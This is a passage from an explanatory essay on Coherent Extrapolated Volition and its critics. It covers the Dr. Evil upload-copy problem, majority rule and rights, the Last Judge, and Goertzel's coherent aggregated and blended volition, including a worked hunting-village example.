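One commenter thought he underestimated ordinary people. The same public that buys meat from cruel farms also supports laws against cruelty to animals, and might well care more if it thought harder about where the meat came from. But people who object to factory farms don't necessarily want to interfere with nature. A reply pointed out that hundreds of organisations worked to preserve natural environments and basically none worked to reduce the suffering of the animals living in them.

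Giving animals votes would not obviously help. Around 20 billion chickens are alive at any time, so if each chicken's vote counted the same as each of seven billion humans' votes, chickens would have about 74% of the vote. The AI would also have to work out what a chicken would want if it knew more and thought faster. In the thread on selective CEV, a commenter argued that anyone who includes dolphins and chimpanzees will find it hard to exclude parrots, dogs and eventually parasitic wasps, whose young eat other insects alive. It is unclear what a wasp would want if it understood this. Another commenter asked for evidence that humans can be extrapolated and dolphins can't.

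A hen has an interest in avoiding pain even if CEV doesn't count her volition, and we can know this without extrapolating what she would want. The programmers could tell the AI to give weight to any being's suffering. That would answer much of Tomasik's objection, but it would also be a moral rule chosen by programmers, which is what Yudkowsky designed CEV to avoid. They would have to decide, for example, how much a wasp's pain matters compared with a child's.

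Tomasik cares much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness, and he thought CEV might be even worse than an AI that turned everything into paperclips, because a universe of paperclips might contain less pain. That view would worry many people who share his concern for animals. In an update dated 2013–2014, he was more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV and to compromise between different values. He still feared what CEV might lead to, but wrote that cooperation means not getting everything you want "in order to avoid getting nothing at all".

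### Dr. Evil's trillion copies

*Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* is a short story set in 2045. The Singularity Institute is a week from running CEV, and its rival, Dr. Evil, is too far behind to build his own superintelligence in time. But he can scan his brain and run it on a computer. He decides to make a trillion copies of himself, because CEV gives every human equal weight and an uploaded human is surely human.

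A person who copies himself would need more than seven billion copies to outnumber seven billion other people. If he starts with one copy and doubles the number each time, he gets there in 33 steps. With 63 billion copies, they make up 90% of the total, and with a trillion, about 99.3%.

He has storage for only a few hundred uploads. Identical copies would add almost nothing to the storage needed, but the AI might count them as one person. He therefore gives each copy a slightly different experience and stores everything they have in common only once. If, for example, an upload takes up a million gigabytes and he has room for 300, each of a trillion copies would have about 300 kilobytes for whatever makes it unique, roughly the size of a small photograph.

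Dr. Evil's trillion copies would agree perfectly if he wants the world to follow his plan and doesn't mind who carries it out. Some readers thought copying himself would fail because every copy would want to rule, which is true if each wants power for itself. One commenter described how the same problem could arise without a villain. A scientist copies himself into trillions of branches, each testing a different hypothesis, and means to merge them when he has the answer. If CEV happens to start before he finishes, he outvotes humanity by accident.

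One proposal was for the AI to give less weight to nearly identical minds by counting hours of unique experience. A man who has lived 300,000 hours, about 34 years, would count as one person, and a copy with one extra hour of its own would count as 1/300,000 of a person. Ten trillion such copies would count as only about 33 million people, though the commenter who suggested the rule feared they would still overwhelm everyone. Dr. Evil would need some two quadrillion copies to match seven billion people of that age. The rule makes his plan much harder, but it also gives a 70-year-old twice the weight of a 35-year-old.

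Another proposal was to discount minds that want the same things, so that the second copy's wish counts for a tenth of the first's, the third's for a hundredth, and so on. However many copies Dr. Evil made, together they would never count for more than 10/9 of a person. But the same would be true of a billion ordinary people who all want to end famine. CEV acts on wishes that many people share, so it can't treat agreement as a sign of cheating. One reader pointed out that an election with similar rules would give a tiny fringe party almost as much influence as the Democrats.

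The AI could instead count only people born before some earlier date. If the programmers chose 2004, when Yudkowsky proposed CEV, nobody could have made copies to influence it. But by 2045 this would probably exclude more than half of the people alive. A commenter also asked why the population of 2000 would be a fairer starting point than that of 1900, since some groups grew much faster than others in between. Tomasik makes a similar point about Catholics, whose numbers are partly due to their church's opposition to birth control. One reply was that Dr. Evil makes his copies to gain influence, while parents mostly don't have children for that reason. That difference is real, but the AI would need to judge people's motives to apply it. Another reader noticed a simpler plan, killing everyone who disagrees, which a cut-off date would not counter unless the AI also extrapolated the dead.

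Wei Dai objected to two principles that CEV shares with preference utilitarianism, the view that one should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible. The principles are to give people what they want and, when they want different things, to give each person equal weight. He did not think the problem was a technical fault that a clever rule could fix. Carl Shulman, another LessWrong writer, pointed out that the same difficulty affects any theory that requires counting people, including one that counts only their happiness, so abandoning preferences would not help. The AI would still need a rule for when two minds count as two people, and Dr. Evil could design his copies to satisfy it.

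### Can the first round extend the vote?

Another response to Dr. Evil was to begin with adults who were born naturally and have never been copied or uploaded, and let their extrapolated volition decide whom to add. Its proposer would at first exclude even people conceived through IVF, reasoning that the others would soon let them in. This caution has some basis, because the first group can later add a few million people who were wrongly left out, but a trillion copies wrongly let in can outvote anyone who tries to remove them.

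Yudkowsky says much the same about chimpanzees, and Phlebas says it about everyone who hasn't won a Nobel Prize. Each reply works only if the people who already have a vote want to extend it. That is a safe assumption for people conceived through IVF, who have parents and friends among the voters, but much less safe for wild animals, or for uploads that ask for a share of the computing power everyone else is using.

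Anyone could also give this reply, whatever group they start with. Al-Qaeda's programmers could start with their own chosen clerics and point out that the clerics are free to include the rest of humanity later. So the fact that a group could extend the vote doesn't show that it is the right group to start with. The first round might not enlarge the group, either. Yudkowsky accepts that a selfish majority might rewrite the procedure to include only themselves.

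If the voters care about chimpanzees, the AI will already protect them, because it acts on what the voters want. Giving chimpanzees their own vote would mainly help if the voters misunderstood what chimpanzees need or later stopped caring. If the voters don't care, chimpanzees will get neither protection nor a vote.

People with power have sometimes agreed to share it. In 1959, Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections, and in 1971 they approved it by a similar margin. A supporter of CEV could say that a good extrapolation of the men of 1959 would have reached the second answer straight away. That may be true, but Swiss women had spent those twelve years arguing with the men, and chimpanzees can't argue their case. Part of the change may also have come from new voters rather than from old ones becoming wiser, since some of the men who voted in 1971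 had been children in 1959.

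## Would it override people and decide their future for them?

Even if everyone had a vote in the first round, a majority could use its votes against the rest. In the 2004 essay, Yudkowsky imagines extrapolated humanity splitting into a selfish bloc of 80% and a kinder bloc of 20%. The larger bloc might vote to disenfranchise the smaller one, or to make sure its members grow up selfish too. He calls this "a real possibility".

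Selfish voters might pass a rule that lets anyone with computing power do what they like with it, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. None of the six billion voters would suffer under this rule, only beings who don't exist yet. The 20% might still block it if they cared enough, because strong wishes count for more.

### Rights that nobody voted for

Christian Rovner told Yudkowsky that this passage made him very uncomfortable, though at first he couldn't say why. He was worried because nothing in the procedure ruled the possibility out.

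Yudkowsky replied that Rovner believed in inalienable rights, which are wrong to violate whatever anyone thinks, and that CEV put those rights to a vote. But an AI can learn about such rights only from people who believe in them, and if most of extrapolated humanity doesn't, the majority may win. Yudkowsky saw no way to prevent this without the programmers, in effect, taking over the world. He expected humanity to put a bill of rights into whatever replaced CEV, but he refused to write one himself because he thought that if he wrote ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

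Taken literally, that gives each right about a 70% chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, a list of ten has about a 3% chance of containing no mistakes. This is a good argument against a long list but a much weaker one against a short list. Russell Wallace made a similar point on SL4 in November 2005, saying that if a hundred of something is bad, the right number isn't always zero. He wanted a single escape clause that would let people reject the path everyone else was taking and follow their own.

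Michael Wilson (2005), answering Wallace in *Re: Extrapolated volition*, said that in theory CEV would add the escape clause on its own if it were a good idea. He doubted this would work in practice, because he thought the result depended on the starting conditions far more than Yudkowsky might like. Wilson preferred not to write rules directly but to adjust the procedure's structure so that it reached some conclusions more easily. But programmers who adjust the structure to make an escape clause more likely also influence the outcome, and other people would find this harder to notice than a written rule.

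Yudkowsky could also reply that removing a built-in rule is harder than adding one later. But if the 80% disenfranchise the 20% first, the 20% can't add the right they need.

### Collective first or individual first

Yudkowsky asked Rovner whether he would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. Rovner answered, "Not over me, but over themselves." Yudkowsky pointed out that this describes a different procedure, in which the AI extrapolates each person separately and gives everyone their own wish.

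Yudkowsky thought humanity might end up giving power to separate individuals but should not start that way. A collective procedure can decide to hand power to individuals, but separate individuals can't rewrite the rules that divide them and govern how they affect one another, so any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent. He said he would start with individuals if they could switch to a collective procedure but could not switch back.

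Individuals could still pool their power voluntarily, but they couldn't bind anyone who refused. Some people would refuse, since even a one-in-a-million chance of refusing would mean about 6,000 refusals among six billion people. Rovner would presumably be content to let those 6,000 go their own way. But they could also veto changes to the common rules, including the rules about who counts as an individual and how much each person gets. If the programmers had wrongly given every infant a sealed universe of its own, for example, the adults might all regret it and be unable to get the infants out.

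Yudkowsky is therefore right that an individual start could make the programmers' mistakes permanent, but a collective start can also make a majority's wrongs permanent, because a majority that has disenfranchised everyone else has no reason to hand power back. Yudkowsky acknowledged to Rovner that if libertarianism is correct, he was wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion, even as a precaution. He had once been a libertarian who ruled out "even the smallest nonconsensual touch", but he had become less sure because people so often affect one another without permission in ordinary life.

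Separate worlds would not guarantee safety either. A comment on *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, a later LessWrong post that would give people individualized utopias, imagines Bob, who doesn't want to hurt anybody. But he wants an ethical AI to have built his utopia, and he thinks an ethical AI must punish heretics. The AI that represents Bob therefore tries to punish his neighbour Steve, who is a heretic. Only rules written by humans protect Steve, and the AI is much better than any human at finding gaps in rules.

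### Wishes about other people

The procedure can treat individuals terribly even without a hostile majority. Thomas Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023) examines a 2016 version in which extrapolated delegates represent billions of people in a parliament. The delegates have to bargain as if a random draw would settle the vote, although it won't.

Suppose one person in a thousand is a fanatic who thinks everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment the AI can devise. In a random draw, the fanatics would have a 0.1% chance of getting this. If the heretics rate the worst punishment at minus 1,000,000 and a lesser one at minus 500, they do better to accept the lesser punishment for certain than to refuse to bargain, which has an expected value of minus 1,000. If the fanatics rate the worst punishment at 100 and the lesser one at 1, they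 prefer the deal too, since it gives them 1 instead of an average of 0.1. Nearly everyone's delegate then votes to punish nearly everyone. The lesser punishment could still be horrific, because a superintelligence can always think of something worse to compare it with.

Yudkowsky later accepted that the imaginary draw gives fanatics far too much power. Removing the draw would take away their threat, but Cederborg points out that any majority that held together, however narrow, could then do whatever it liked to everyone else, which raises Rovner's worry again.

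Cederborg thinks both versions have the same fault. Other people have wishes about Steve, and Steve has no meaningful influence over which of those wishes the AI adopts, because billions of people outvote him. Cederborg argues that this is true of any AI that does what a group wants. In his modified version, "MPCEV", the AI would ignore a wish about any person unless the wish showed concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of counting it.

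One LessWrong commenter replied that humanity's volition needn't put the group first. It could include boundaries, like those of homes and countries, and give each person's values more weight within that person's boundaries. Humanity might well choose this, but Steve couldn't insist on it under CEV.

Steve's lack of control over the decision doesn't by itself make a bad outcome likely. His danger depends on how many people would still want to hurt others after extrapolation. In a comment on *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Cederborg notes that the idea that heretics deserve eternal torture has recurred throughout history. That is evidence about people as they are, and Yudkowsky expects extrapolation to weaken such wishes. But if he is right, Cederborg's rule would rarely change the outcome, so adopting it would sacrifice little and would protect people like Steve if Yudkowsky turned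 out to be wrong.

The rule still needs much interpretation. An inquisitor who burns Steve to save his soul believes he is concerned for Steve's well-being. If Steve is a murderer, his victims' families may want him in prison, and he presumably wouldn't approve. The AI could count their wish only by treating it as a wish about their own safety. Cederborg says giving individuals this influence is necessary but not sufficient. The rule is also a moral one written by programmers, as a bill of rights would be.

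### What can a Last Judge prevent?

Yudkowsky's only other protection for Rovner was the Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. He suggested choosing someone tolerant and broad-minded. He wasn't sure the finished theory of Friendly AI would require a judge, and he warned that setting one up safely would be difficult.

Yudkowsky would let the judge reject the outcome but not edit it, because editing it would be steering humanity's future. A judge who could keep rejecting outcomes until a favourite came up would be steering too, which is one reason he limits the programmers to about three tries. Choosing among three outcomes gives them 1.6 bits of influence (the base-2 logarithm of 3), compared with one bit for a single yes or no.

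A judge could easily reject an obvious catastrophe, such as the mass punishment in Cederborg's example, but good futures are harder to judge. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines showing America in 2000 to people from 1800. He thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea if it led to this. Since even a good future would shock people today, a judge's horror is weak evidence that a future has gone wrong.

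Suppose, with made-up numbers, that nine in ten predicted outcomes are good. The judge correctly rejects 80% of the bad ones but also rejects 30% of the good ones because they look strange. The chance of a bad future then falls from 10% to about 3% among those the judge approves, but about 77% of the futures the judge rejects are good. If stopping leaves humanity facing somebody else's careless AI, many of these rejections could lead to disaster.

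Yudkowsky gives an example of how hard the decision could be. The judge sees weeping parents who have lost their infants, reads wise-sounding philosophical arguments for what happened, and must decide whether to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky says that if he wrote ten questions like this, he would not get all ten right.

The judge also has to accept or reject the whole outcome. Ben Goertzel objected to this in *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*. If people who become much wiser each end up with one of a few outlooks, largely because of circumstances, CEV might select the most common one. A judge who disliked this could stop it, but couldn't give each outlook a share of the universe according to how often people reach it. Goertzel admitted that perhaps nobody would want such a division, whichever outlook they reached.

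After the judge says yes, nobody can switch the AI off. The judge also sees only a prediction, so if the AI has misunderstood humanity and its forecast contains the same error, the outcome may look fine. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg adds that having a judge doesn't make it less urgent to choose the right goal. That is fair, since programmers could attach the same check to almost any goal, and the check might fail.

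### Asking instead of predicting

None of these safeguards involves asking most people what they want. A participant in the 2010 LessWrong thread thought the AI should ask them. If people said that conquering death was not a priority, the AI should reply that it didn't understand and ask why, instead of going ahead. If it needed to know what humanity would want in a thousand years, it should wait a thousand years and ask then. The participant wanted "collective expressed" volition in place of "coherent extrapolated" volition, with the AI helping people to negotiate.

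One participant had suggested sending people who didn't mind death to LessWrong, then asking them again. The same participant replied that an AI could save a lot of time by simulating this, and that if the simulated people wished it had started tackling death right away, it could grant their wish.

Delay matters because about 150,000 people die every day, or around 55 million over a year of discussion. But the AI wouldn't need a worldwide discussion before offering to treat people who wanted to live, and it could leave alone those who refused. Prediction is much more useful for decisions that nobody can opt out of, such as whether to stop a laboratory from building a second superintelligence. The laboratory might say no, and waiting for its consent could kill everyone else.

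Accurately predicting that someone would agree is different from getting their agreement. A doctor who is sure that a conscious patient will consent to an operation still has to ask. Yudkowsky has a similar rule for friends, who should stop extrapolating where the other person would stop agreeing. He wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred protested. He mentions parents and children as a dangerous exception that society recognises.

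Yudkowsky allows the AI to go further because "genies ain't human". If Fred orders a genie to grant a wish that will kill him, and tells it to stop arguing, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting the wish and shooting Fred. This is a good reason for a powerful AI to refuse some requests, but not for it to do something to Fred that he has refused, and CEV could do both.

Yudkowsky argues that friends should be restrained in deciding for one another because people predict one another badly and like to meddle. A superintelligence might have neither fault. But a person may also object because it is his own life, and better predictions don't answer that objection. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of any being that imposed an "extrapolated volition" on him and told him it was what he really wanted. He supposed most people would feel the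 same.

Yudkowsky thinks it would harm people if CEV argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, because they should invent their own philosophies. Otherwise they might one day find that asking their volition was the only way they knew to answer a question. He wants a CEV that will "shut up and help", and he gives it no moral authority, so he wouldn't feel any obligation to change his own opinions to match it. Hiding the reasoning would protect people's independence of mind, but it would also leave them living under decisions whose reasons they couldn't examine, which would make it very hard for anyone to show that the AI had made a mistake.

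### Would people still grow up?

When Samantha Atkins asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead of relying on an AI, Yudkowsky answered that the best plan he could imagine was for CEV to give humanity "a breathing space to grow up". He added that the programmers and donors were human and meant to fix these problems, so in an abstract sense humanity would be solving them itself. This second answer is weak for everyone who was neither a programmer nor a donor. The first is better, because people can't improve themselves if an AI built by someone else kills them before they have the chance.

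Goertzel complained that CEV would give people a world based on how they were expected to grow, without their having to do the growing themselves. In his example, part of being Fred is discovering for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way. If an AI works this out and arranges his world accordingly, it deprives him of that discovery. Goertzel also wondered whether a mind without any of its inconsistencies would still be human.

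His 2005 message to SL4 suggests a way to keep people involved. People would build a machine to extrapolate humanity's volition, study the result together, and then build another to extrapolate the volition of those who had studied it. Once the results largely agreed for a few rounds, people might begin to trust the answer. He offered the idea mainly for amusement. The process would give people a real part in the decision, but the results might agree because people had started deferring to the machines, which is the dependence Yudkowsky feared.

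The 2011 post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* raises the concern that if an AI could answer every question, people would remain ignorant only because humanity had chosen to work things out slowly. A researcher trying to understand intelligence, or an economist hoping for a Nobel Prize, would be working on an artificial puzzle.

Commenters suggested that the AI could stop taking requests, or could refuse to solve one problem until humanity had solved another. The author wasn't satisfied, because the AI would still exist. One commenter replied that the problems would be artificial in the same sense if humanity could have built the AI but chose not to. Another said that an AI able to solve every human problem would also solve the problem of having nothing worthwhile to do. A third thought this was playing with words, since people in a 99% ideal world could still suffer a crippling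 boredom that the AI couldn't cure.

People still play chess although computers beat them easily, so an activity can keep its value when a machine does it better. Research may be different, because part of its appeal is finding out something that nobody knows. People who care about that would lose something real, but it is hard to weigh that loss very heavily against curing diseases.

Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would do much less than these critics feared. He guessed that people would want it to give civilisation emergency first aid and not "decide our futures for us". If it stayed longer, it might impose only the few background rules he imagined for a Nice Place to Live. Even such a rule could change every life enormously while leaving the details alone. For example, one present background rule is that people age, grow weaker and die, and Yudkowsky wanted the opposite. He was also only predicting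 that humanity would choose these limits, and nothing in the initial dynamic would make CEV follow them.

He also expected direct voting to replace CEV as people became wiser and their actual decisions came closer to their extrapolated ones. But the AI would judge when people had become wise enough by comparing their decisions with its own extrapolation. If the extrapolation was wrong, people who rightly disagreed with it would seem unwise to the AI and might never get to vote.

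In his December 2005 critique, Hibbard accused the Institute of planning for a "final" state of the human future. He thought history had no end, and he wanted the AI and humanity to keep interacting instead of having a machine calculate humanity's volition once, in advance. Hibbard partly misread the proposal, because Yudkowsky writes about a final procedure, which could let people go on changing for ever, and CEV can replace itself.

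But replacing CEV doesn't guarantee that later generations could replace its successor. When Yudkowsky told Rovner that humanity would probably adopt a bill of rights, he added that it might bind every later system "forever, even if we change our minds later". The people alive at the start would then have made a permanent decision for everyone after them. Few people would object to a permanent ban on torture, but a mistaken rule could be just as permanent.

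## What did Ben Goertzel propose instead?

Ben Goertzel responded to these problems by leaving out the extrapolation. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, posted on his blog on 12 March 2010, he proposed that an AI should look for a consistent set of goals and beliefs close to those people already hold. He called this coherent aggregated volition (CAV), using "volition" in the ordinary sense of what a person chooses.

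Goertzel was trying to build an AGI himself. When Luke Muehlhauser interviewed him for *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), Goertzel chaired the AGI company Novamente and had founded a series of AGI conferences. He had also advised the Singularity Institute, which had helped found OpenCog, his open-source AGI project. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, Goertzel and Pitt (2012) wrote that the Institute had since come to prefer closed development, while they wanted to work in the open.

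Goertzel divided the problem of building a beneficial AGI into three parts: the AI must pursue its goals rationally, keep to the spirit of those goals as it rewrites itself, and have good goals. Like CEV, CAV addresses only the third. Goertzel was much more confident than Yudkowsky about the other two. He thought the OpenCog design had a high chance of producing an AI that pursued its goals rationally, so the main open question was whether the goals would stay stable. He left his ideas about that for a later post. In *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015), he described OpenCog as a comprehensive design with a partial implementation, and said nobody could know for certain how well the full system would work.

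### Goals and the beliefs behind them

CAV combines "gobses", where a "gobs" is Goertzel's abbreviation for "goal and belief set". He groups goals with beliefs because people define their goals in terms that depend on their beliefs. For instance, two villagers who both want to protect the village want quite different things if one believes that wolves threaten it and the other believes that witches do. Goertzel allows that a person may hold several gobses to different degrees, and that a gobs may contain contradictions.

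The AI also needs a way to measure how far apart two gobses are, which Goertzel calls a gobs metric. The simplest metric would count the questions on which they disagree. People may disagree about the metric too, since one person may think a difference over religion matters more than a difference over taxes, but Goertzel expects their metrics to differ less than their gobses. The AI could look for a compact metric that is close to the ones people use. That would require a measure of the distance between metrics, which Goertzel would assume because going any further seemed like "overkill". The programmers would have to choose a measure at some level, even if he had gone further.

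### Four things to maximise

Given a population of people with different gobses, the AI searches for a single gobs that does well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to the gobses people hold, and the amount of evidence for its beliefs. One way to combine these is to give each a weight and add them up. If G is a candidate and G₁ to Gₙ are the gobses of n people, the AI would look for the G with the highest

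score(G) = a × consistency(G) + b × compactness(G) + c × average similarity(G; G₁, …, Gₙ) + d × evidence(G)

where a, b, c and d are the weights. Goertzel doesn't commit himself to a weighted sum. He also mentions looking for a Pareto optimum, a gobs that no other gobs can beat on one criterion without doing worse on another. This avoids choosing weights, but it usually leaves a great many winners. The most compact gobs and the most popular one may both qualify, for example, and the AI still has to pick.

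Compactness measures how briefly a computer could represent the gobs, so it favours general principles over long lists of exceptions. Goertzel and Pitt illustrate its effect with Bob Jones, who often wants to kill all Martians but deeply aspires to be nonviolent. CEV would leave out the killing because of Bob's aspiration. CAV would leave it out because presumably few people want it, and because it doesn't fit into the most compact and consistent account of human values. CAV's result therefore depends on what everyone else wants, and if most people hated Martians, Bob's aspiration would do little to keep the killing out.

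Compactness can also count against small groups. Suppose a special rule must matter to 1% of people before the similarity it adds to the gobs makes up for the compactness it takes away. The AI will then leave out any custom that matters to fewer people than that, such as one kept only by a people of 700,000, which is far less than 1% of the world's population.

The evidence criterion partly replaces the *knew more* condition in CEV. Goertzel wanted a bias towards factual correctness, but did not want it to always override people's attitudes. If someone has built a life around a false belief, it is hard to tell how he would respond to the truth, partly because that depends on how the people around him respond. Goertzel thought that even a superintelligence might find this difficult to predict. CAV gives a higher score to beliefs that have more evidence behind them, instead of trying to predict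 how people would respond to the truth. The weight d determines how much popularity the evidence can outweigh.

### Three villagers and a hunt

An invented example shows how the search might work. Susie, Fred and Steve each give an opinion on three statements:

- p: the animals suffer badly in the hunt.
- q: the village could live well without hunting.
- r: the village should stop hunting.

All three villagers agree that r holds exactly when p and q both hold. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, Susie's answers to p, q and r are (1, 1, 1), Fred's are (1, 0, 0) and Steve's are (0, 1, 0), so each villager is consistent.

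If they vote on each statement separately, p and q each win by two to one, and r loses by two to one. The majority view is therefore (1, 1, 0), meaning that the animals suffer, the village doesn't need the hunt, and the hunt should go on, which contradicts the villagers' own rule.

CAV compares whole sets of answers instead. The table shows the number of statements on which each set differs from each villager's answers. In the last column, a difference on r counts as w, while a difference on p or q still counts as 1.

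| Set of answers | Susie | Fred | Steve | Total | Total with weight w on r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1), Susie's | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 + 2w |
| (1, 0, 0), Fred's | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 + w |
| (0, 1, 0), Steve's | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 + w |
| (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 + w |
| (1, 1, 0), inconsistent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 + w |

Among the consistent sets, the villagers' own sets tie at 4 when the weight w is 1, and (0, 0, 0) is worse at 5. Susie's total is 2 + 2w, while Fred's and Steve's are each 3 + w. If w is below 1, Susie's set has the lowest total and the hunt stops. If w is above 1, Fred's and Steve's sets tie for the lowest total, and the hunt continues under either. Nothing the villagers have said determines what w should be.

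The inconsistent set is closer to the villagers' views than any consistent one. Goertzel makes consistency one of four criteria rather than a requirement, so the AI could choose the inconsistent set if it gave consistency too little weight. With w at 1, this happens if avoiding the contradiction counts for less than avoiding one extra disagreement.

Evidence could also settle the matter. Suppose the villagers visit a neighbouring village that gave up hunting and is doing well. That supports q, so Fred's set ranks lower. If they also find good evidence that the animals suffer, Steve's set ranks lower as well. If the AI gives evidence enough weight, it then ends the hunt, even though two of the three villagers want to keep it. CEV would probably do the same, since Fred and Steve would both accept r once they knew the facts. CAV can therefore depart from present opinion, by an amount that depends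 on how much weight the AI gives to evidence.

### Who sets the weights?

Besides the metric, Goertzel lists six choices he has left open: how to average, which model of computation to use for measuring compactness, which logic to use for checking consistency, how to combine the criteria, how to measure evidence, and which search algorithm to use. Even if each had only three reasonable options, there would be 729 versions of CAV. Most would probably give a result opposed to famine, but their results on the hunt could differ.

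The choice of average affects how much the AI compromises with a minority. Suppose 90 people hold one gobs and 10 hold another, the two are 10 units apart, and the AI can choose any point on the line between them. If it minimises the average distance to people's gobs, it picks the majority's gobs exactly. If it minimises the average squared distance, it moves one unit towards the minority. If it minimises the greatest distance to anyone's gobs, it picks the midpoint. Goertzel suggests an adjustable kind of average that includes all three, if the last is counted as the limiting case.

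Goertzel called the free parameters "a feature not a bug". He thought CAV would produce a family of goal systems rather than automatically producing one, and that different groups might argue for different settings. Acknowledging these choices is more candid than pretending they don't exist. But villagers who know that the hunt ends at w = 0.9 and survives at w = 1.1 will argue about w just as they argued about the hunt. If the programmers choose w for them, the programmers have the kind of influence that Yudkowsky wanted to deny them.

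Goertzel thought it was too early to insist that a superintelligence be a singleton, a single decision-making power with no rival able to check it. Roko Mijic, another writer on CEV, had included this in a list of desirable properties. CAV could provide the goals of a singleton, of one AI among several with roughly equal power, or of a group of AIs with different settings. A group might suit people who can't agree on w, but they would need to agree on what happens when the AIs come into conflict.

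### Repairing beliefs one at a time

Goertzel's only experimental evidence bearing on CEV came from his PLN reasoning system, where repairing beliefs one at a time sometimes led far away from a consistent set that was close to the starting beliefs. To see how this could happen, suppose Fred has ten beliefs in a row, each of which should match its neighbours, and he answers no to the first and yes to the other nine. Changing the first would make them all consistent. But if he changes the second to match the first, it clashes with the third, so he changes that too, and continues until he has made nine changes and answers no to everything.

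Goertzel gives no figures, so readers can't tell how often this happened in PLN or how far the beliefs moved. The result is also less damaging to CEV than it may appear, because CEV isn't meant to find the nearest consistent set. Yudkowsky expects some wishes to change a lot, and if Fred changes his mind because he has learned something, the change isn't an error just because a smaller one would have made him consistent. The PLN experiments are still a good reason to distrust an AI that improves Fred through a long series of small repairs and assumes the result is still close to him. Yudkowsky's measure of distance could show the AI that Fred had changed a lot, but not that some of the change was unnecessary.

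CAV compares every candidate directly with the gobses people started with, so a needlessly distant candidate gets a low score. The AI still has to find a better one. A hundred yes-or-no questions allow more than 10³⁰ sets of answers, too many to check one by one. Goertzel describes the search as "multi-extremal", meaning there may be many separate peaks, and a search that only climbs the nearest peak can miss the highest. His warning about small repairs therefore also applies to a badly designed version of CAV.

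### What his readers asked

A reader called Terren commented that Yudkowsky's main aim was a provably friendly AI, and that CAV almost certainly wasn't provably friendly. Goertzel agreed and added a note to the post. He thought people might prove interesting theorems about CAV's benefits and limits without ever proving that it was safe. He also doubted that CEV would do any better, since nobody had formalised it even as far as CAV, which was "not too far". The comparison is fair, because proving that an AI meets a standard requires stating that standard mathematically. Goertzel and Pitt later hoped only to improve the odds of friendliness. They thought a guarantee was unachievable, since it might require new mathematics, a formal definition of friendliness and even a formal description of the physical world.

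Goertzel expected CAV to become realistic for the whole of humanity once people understood the brain well and could scan it non-invasively, perhaps within a few decades. Another reader, Tim Tyler, asked what would happen if intelligent machines arrived first. Goertzel replied that an AGI "oriented generally toward pleasing people" might invent the scanners itself and then carry out CAV. Tyler objected that this assumed they had already solved the problem, because later versions are easy if people get the first AGI right. Goertzel agreed that getting the first one right was the hard part, and said he had spent most of his research effort on it for 14 years. CAV therefore leaves open what the AI should want in the meantime, which was also Hibbard's complaint about CEV.

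Ed Porter asked how CAV would handle the importance of different goals. He pointed out that people commonly think it fair for a minority's strong desire to sometimes outweigh the majority's weaker, opposing one. Another commenter guessed that Goertzel meant to include importance in later versions, since OpenCog already tracked it. Goertzel said only that a more detailed account would discuss such issues.

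Suppose Fred and Steve each count a disagreement about r as 1, but Susie can't bear the hunt and counts it as 3. Her set still totals 4, while Fred's and Steve's now total 6 each, so the hunt stops. CAV can therefore protect a minority with strong feelings, but only if the AI knows that Susie's 3 and Fred's 1 are on the same scale. A detailed account of CAV would need to explain how to make this comparison between people, which CEV also requires, but Goertzel doesn't explain it.

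Porter also doubted that the governments and companies that owned the first AGIs would hand such power to the public. He wanted society to become collectively more intelligent first. Goertzel expected AGI to arrive sooner than that. He thought a powerful AGI running CAV could find something valuable even with people as they were, because common human gobses (sets of goals and beliefs) are all "pretty damn similar" compared with the other possibilities. But Fred and Susie still disagree about the hunt, even though their goals are similar compared with those of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips.

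### From an average to a blend

In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt suggested that coherent *blended* volition, or CBV, might be a better name for the core idea. They said people too easily took CAV to mean the average of everyone's views, which Goertzel had not intended. The misreading is understandable because average similarity is one of his four criteria, but a gobs that is similar to most people's isn't itself an average. CAV picks a whole set of answers. Averaging the villagers' answers would instead give two-thirds of a yes to p, two-thirds of a yes to q and one-third of a yes to r, which wouldn't settle what the village should do.

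The new name comes from conceptual blending, a theory that Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner set out in 2002. On this theory, people create a new concept by combining key parts of existing ones into a whole with its own character. A houseboat, for example, combines features of a house and a boat rather than being halfway between them. The villagers might similarly decide to keep the tracking, the feast and the contest to become chief, but let the animals go. This option isn't in the table, because the three statements allow only for stopping the hunt or continuing it.

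Goertzel and Pitt write that the parties must also agree "to some extent" that the blend contains enough of the essential elements of their own views. The LessWrong wiki entry on CBV describes the result as something "with which no human would disagree", which is far more demanding. If each person independently had a 99.9% chance of accepting a blend, a group of 1,000 would have about a 37% chance of unanimous acceptance, and humanity as a whole would have almost no chance. Goertzel and Pitt's condition is more realistic, but somebody still has to decide how much agreement is enough.

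For CBV, Goertzel and Pitt also wanted people to find their common values together over the Internet, instead of leaving the job to a program as CEV does. Their model is a method from *Solving Tough Problems*, a 2004 book they attribute to Adam Kahane and Peter Senge, and they say the method helped end apartheid peacefully in South Africa. People with opposing views explore possible futures together in great detail. This helps them trust one another, draws their attention away from abstract slogans, and can lead to ideas that nobody with a single point of view would have had. Goertzel and Pitt thought the process might involve much of the same extrapolation as CEV. For example, when Fred and Susie spend a week imagining the village without its hunt, each may find out what they would want if the hunt ended.

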